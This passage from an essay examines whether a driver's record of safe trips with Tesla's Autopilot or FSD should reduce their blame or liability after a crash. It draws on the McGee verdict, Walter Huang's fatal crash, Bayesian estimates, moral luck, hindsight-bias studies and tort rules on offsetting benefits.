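The verdict doesn't show how much of Tesla's 33% was due to McGee's growing confidence, because the jury also heard about the missing alert, the choice of road and Tesla's advertising, and didn't assign a percentage to each. Another jury might have reached a very different figure. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and has settled at least four other Autopilot cases since the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). This suggests that the company takes the risk of similar verdicts seriously, but settlements don't show how a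 court would treat a driver's record.

The argument may also be weaker for someone who crashes today. Tesla has dropped the name Autopilot, watches drivers through a camera and includes "Supervised" in the name of its newer system. Drivers who have received clearer warnings will find it harder to argue that the maker misled them. But the newer system makes fewer mistakes on more kinds of road, so its owners have more good drives that make them comfortable with it. If makers know that better performance makes people less attentive, a court could reasonably expect them to improve driver monitoring too.

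### Does a good record earn a lighter sentence?

Judges have the most freedom to consider a driver's history at sentencing. The Arizona court gave Vasquez three years of supervised probation, and the California court gave Riad two years. Neither went to prison, although people had died in both crashes. But both sentences followed pleas, so they don't establish that a history of safe trips with automation is a mitigating circumstance.

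A closer comparison is the 2008 English guidelines on causing death by driving, which have since been replaced. Under them, courts should not automatically treat a good driving record as mitigation, but they could give weight to exemplary driving, such as driving an ambulance or a bus for many years without incident.

Years of safe ambulance driving show skill and care, but years of safely letting a car drive show the same only if the driver was supervising it. Suppose a driver asks for leniency because they have used the system 500 times without harming anyone, but the car's logs show that they were reading messages on most of those trips. Their record is then evidence that they took the same risk hundreds of times. A shorter record with no attention warnings would be a much better basis for leniency.

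### What one driver's record can prove

An owner would need to drive about 6 million miles without a major collision to be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that their car's collision rate was no worse than the rate for manually driven Teslas, which is one every 2 million miles. That would take 500 years at 12,000 miles a year.

Seen another way, suppose a car is equally likely to be a good one, with a major collision every 2 million miles, or a bad one, with a major collision every 200,000. Both will probably get through 12,000 miles without one. The chance is e^(−0.006), or 99.4%, for the good car and e^(−0.06), or 94.2%, for the bad one. After a year without a collision, the chance that the driver has the good car has risen from 50% to:

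0.994 / (0.994 + 0.942) = 51%

A near miss should change the driver's mind about the car far more than a year of calm commuting. Suppose the good car makes a serious mistake every 600,000 miles and the bad one every 60,000. The chance of at least one such mistake in 12,000 miles is about 2% for the good car and 18% for the bad one. If the driver has had to correct one, the chance that they have the bad car rises from 50% to about 90%. Drivers who have just had a calm year may not feel that a near miss matters this much.

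Teslas on FSD together cover 6 million miles in less than six hours, so the fleet's record provides evidence that a single driver's can't. A driver who wants to show that it was reasonable to switch the system on would therefore do better to cite the fleet's record than their own, despite the doubts about how Tesla compiles it. The fleet's record would help only a driver who supervised the system about as well as the average user, which a court could check against the car's logs.

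### Walter Huang's complaints

Walter Huang's case shows that a few bad experiences can matter more than many good ones. On 23 March 2018, Huang was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Where the highway divided, the car steered out of its lane and hit a concrete barrier at about 70 mph, killing him.

Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. The NTSB found that the car had begun to do so twice in the month before the crash, once just four days before it, and that he had corrected it both times. His family said he had also complained to Tesla, but Tesla said it could find no record of a complaint about Autopilot. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and had relied on Autopilot too much.

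Suppose Huang had passed that point on Autopilot 40 times, and the car had made an error on two of those trips. If he had started by treating every error rate as equally likely, he should have estimated the chance of an error on the next trip as (2 + 1)/(40 + 2), or about 7%. That figure already includes the 38 safe trips. With a barrier ahead, a 7% chance of an error easily justifies holding the wheel and watching the road, which would have taken him almost no effort.

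At trial, his complaints could have helped both sides. They showed that he knew about the danger, so a jury could have put more of the fault on him and reduced what his family received. They also suggested that the car's mistake was repeatable, which would have supported the claim that the car was defective. Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum just before the trial, so no verdict shows which would have mattered more.

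### Good luck and bad luck

Two drivers with identical records look down for a phone at the same junction. One reaches an empty verge on the other side, but the other hits two people beside a parked car. They behaved equally badly, though only the second killed someone. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed such cases in a pair of 1976 papers, and Williams introduced the term "moral luck" to describe them.

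Nagel imagined a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked and hits a child who runs into the road. The driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had appeared, he would have been just as negligent but would have had little to reproach himself for. Nagel thought this conflicted with the plausible principle that people shouldn't be judged for things outside their control, and he saw no easy solution.

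Williams described a driver who hits a child through no fault of his own. That driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander won't feel, and people would think less of him if he felt none. So a driver who reasonably relied on the car may still owe the victim an apology and practical help, even though the driver deserves no blame.

Nagel's principle gives a driver with a good record only limited help, because it discounts good luck as well as bad. A driver who calls a crash bad luck, because they had done the same thing hundreds of times without one, would also have to discount the luck that kept those earlier drives safe. Autopilot locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he was lucky that nobody was in the way on those occasions. If luck is set aside, he has to be judged on how closely he watched the road and what he did when the car warned him, and that record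 is worse than his successful drives suggest.

Psychologists have found that people let luck influence their judgements. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told participants about a surgeon who chose to perform a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions.

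*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) showed how much hindsight could matter in court. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and about a quarter thought it should. Others read that the flood had happened and judged whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. More than half said it had, and a warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

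A driver's record could help to correct hindsight bias. Jurors who know that a car failed to brake may think that anyone could have predicted the failure. Evidence that it had braked correctly at the same place every morning would help them see the situation as the driver saw it beforehand. This is probably the fairest use of a personal record, because it doesn't depend on the record proving that the car was safe.

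The same bias can make a record look better than it is. In experiments Dillon and Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose project had simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also tended to make riskier choices. A driver who gets home after three lockouts may similarly remember the trip as a success, although each lockout should have counted as a warning.

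### Do past benefits offset a later harm?

A driver might make the bolder claim that if using the system has made them safer for years, others have benefited, and perhaps this should count in the driver's favour when they do hurt someone.

The law of compensation gives almost no support to the idea that a history of safe reliance reduces a driver's liability. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients still has to compensate the one they injure through carelessness. American law has a narrow rule for offsetting benefits. Under section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a court may reduce damages if the wrongful conduct that harmed the victim also benefited the same victim's interest that it harmed. The people a driver didn't hit in earlier years are not the victim, and they can't waive the victim's claim.

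The claim also counts the benefits twice. Suppose the system halves a driver's risk of a serious crash as long as they supervise it. That is a good reason to switch it on, but the claim counts the same benefit again as a reason to reduce liability. If the car crashes while the driver is watching carefully, they probably weren't negligent, so there is no fault for past benefits to offset. If it crashes because they were reading a message, the past benefits don't offset that fault, because the driver could have had all of them without reading the message.

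Tesla made a version of this claim for manufacturers. It argued in a motion that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others, and that holding manufacturers liable for those few would discourage companies from offering such features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

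Tesla's argument is unconvincing because the company could have protected most users without emboldening the careless ones. A longer lockout after repeated inattention would have taken little away from Autopilot's careful users. A system's past benefits are a good reason not to ban it, but they do little to excuse a fault that the maker could easily have corrected.

### Credit for a good record of overriding

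If a history of safely deferring to the car counts in a driver's favour, a history of safely overriding it should too, although the two records are evidence of different things. It would be unfair to treat someone who trusted the car 500 times as experienced and someone who corrected it 50 times as nervous.

A driver who lets the car handle a queue ahead finds out whether it stops. If they brake first, they don't find out what the car would have done, so an uneventful override shows only that intervening did no harm. After 50 overrides, the driver who brakes on an 8% suspicion that the car is making a mistake has probably corrected about four real mistakes, but neither they nor a court can tell which four. Their record therefore can't show that they judge the road better than the car does.

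A history of safe reliance can show that the driver was paying attention. A log of prompt, gentle braking could therefore be more useful in court than a log of trips without any intervention, which would look the same if the driver had been daydreaming. The braking log would help most in a case about whether the driver had failed to watch the road. It would help much less if the car had been driving correctly and the driver had steered it into someone, because having been right before doesn't make that swerve reasonable.

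The kind of override also matters. McGee was overriding his car too when he pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph that Autopilot allowed on that road. In the Katy crash, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which also "overrode" the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, but investigators haven't established why he pressed it. A long history of making the car go faster than the system allowed would suggest impatience, even if every one of those trips had ended safely.
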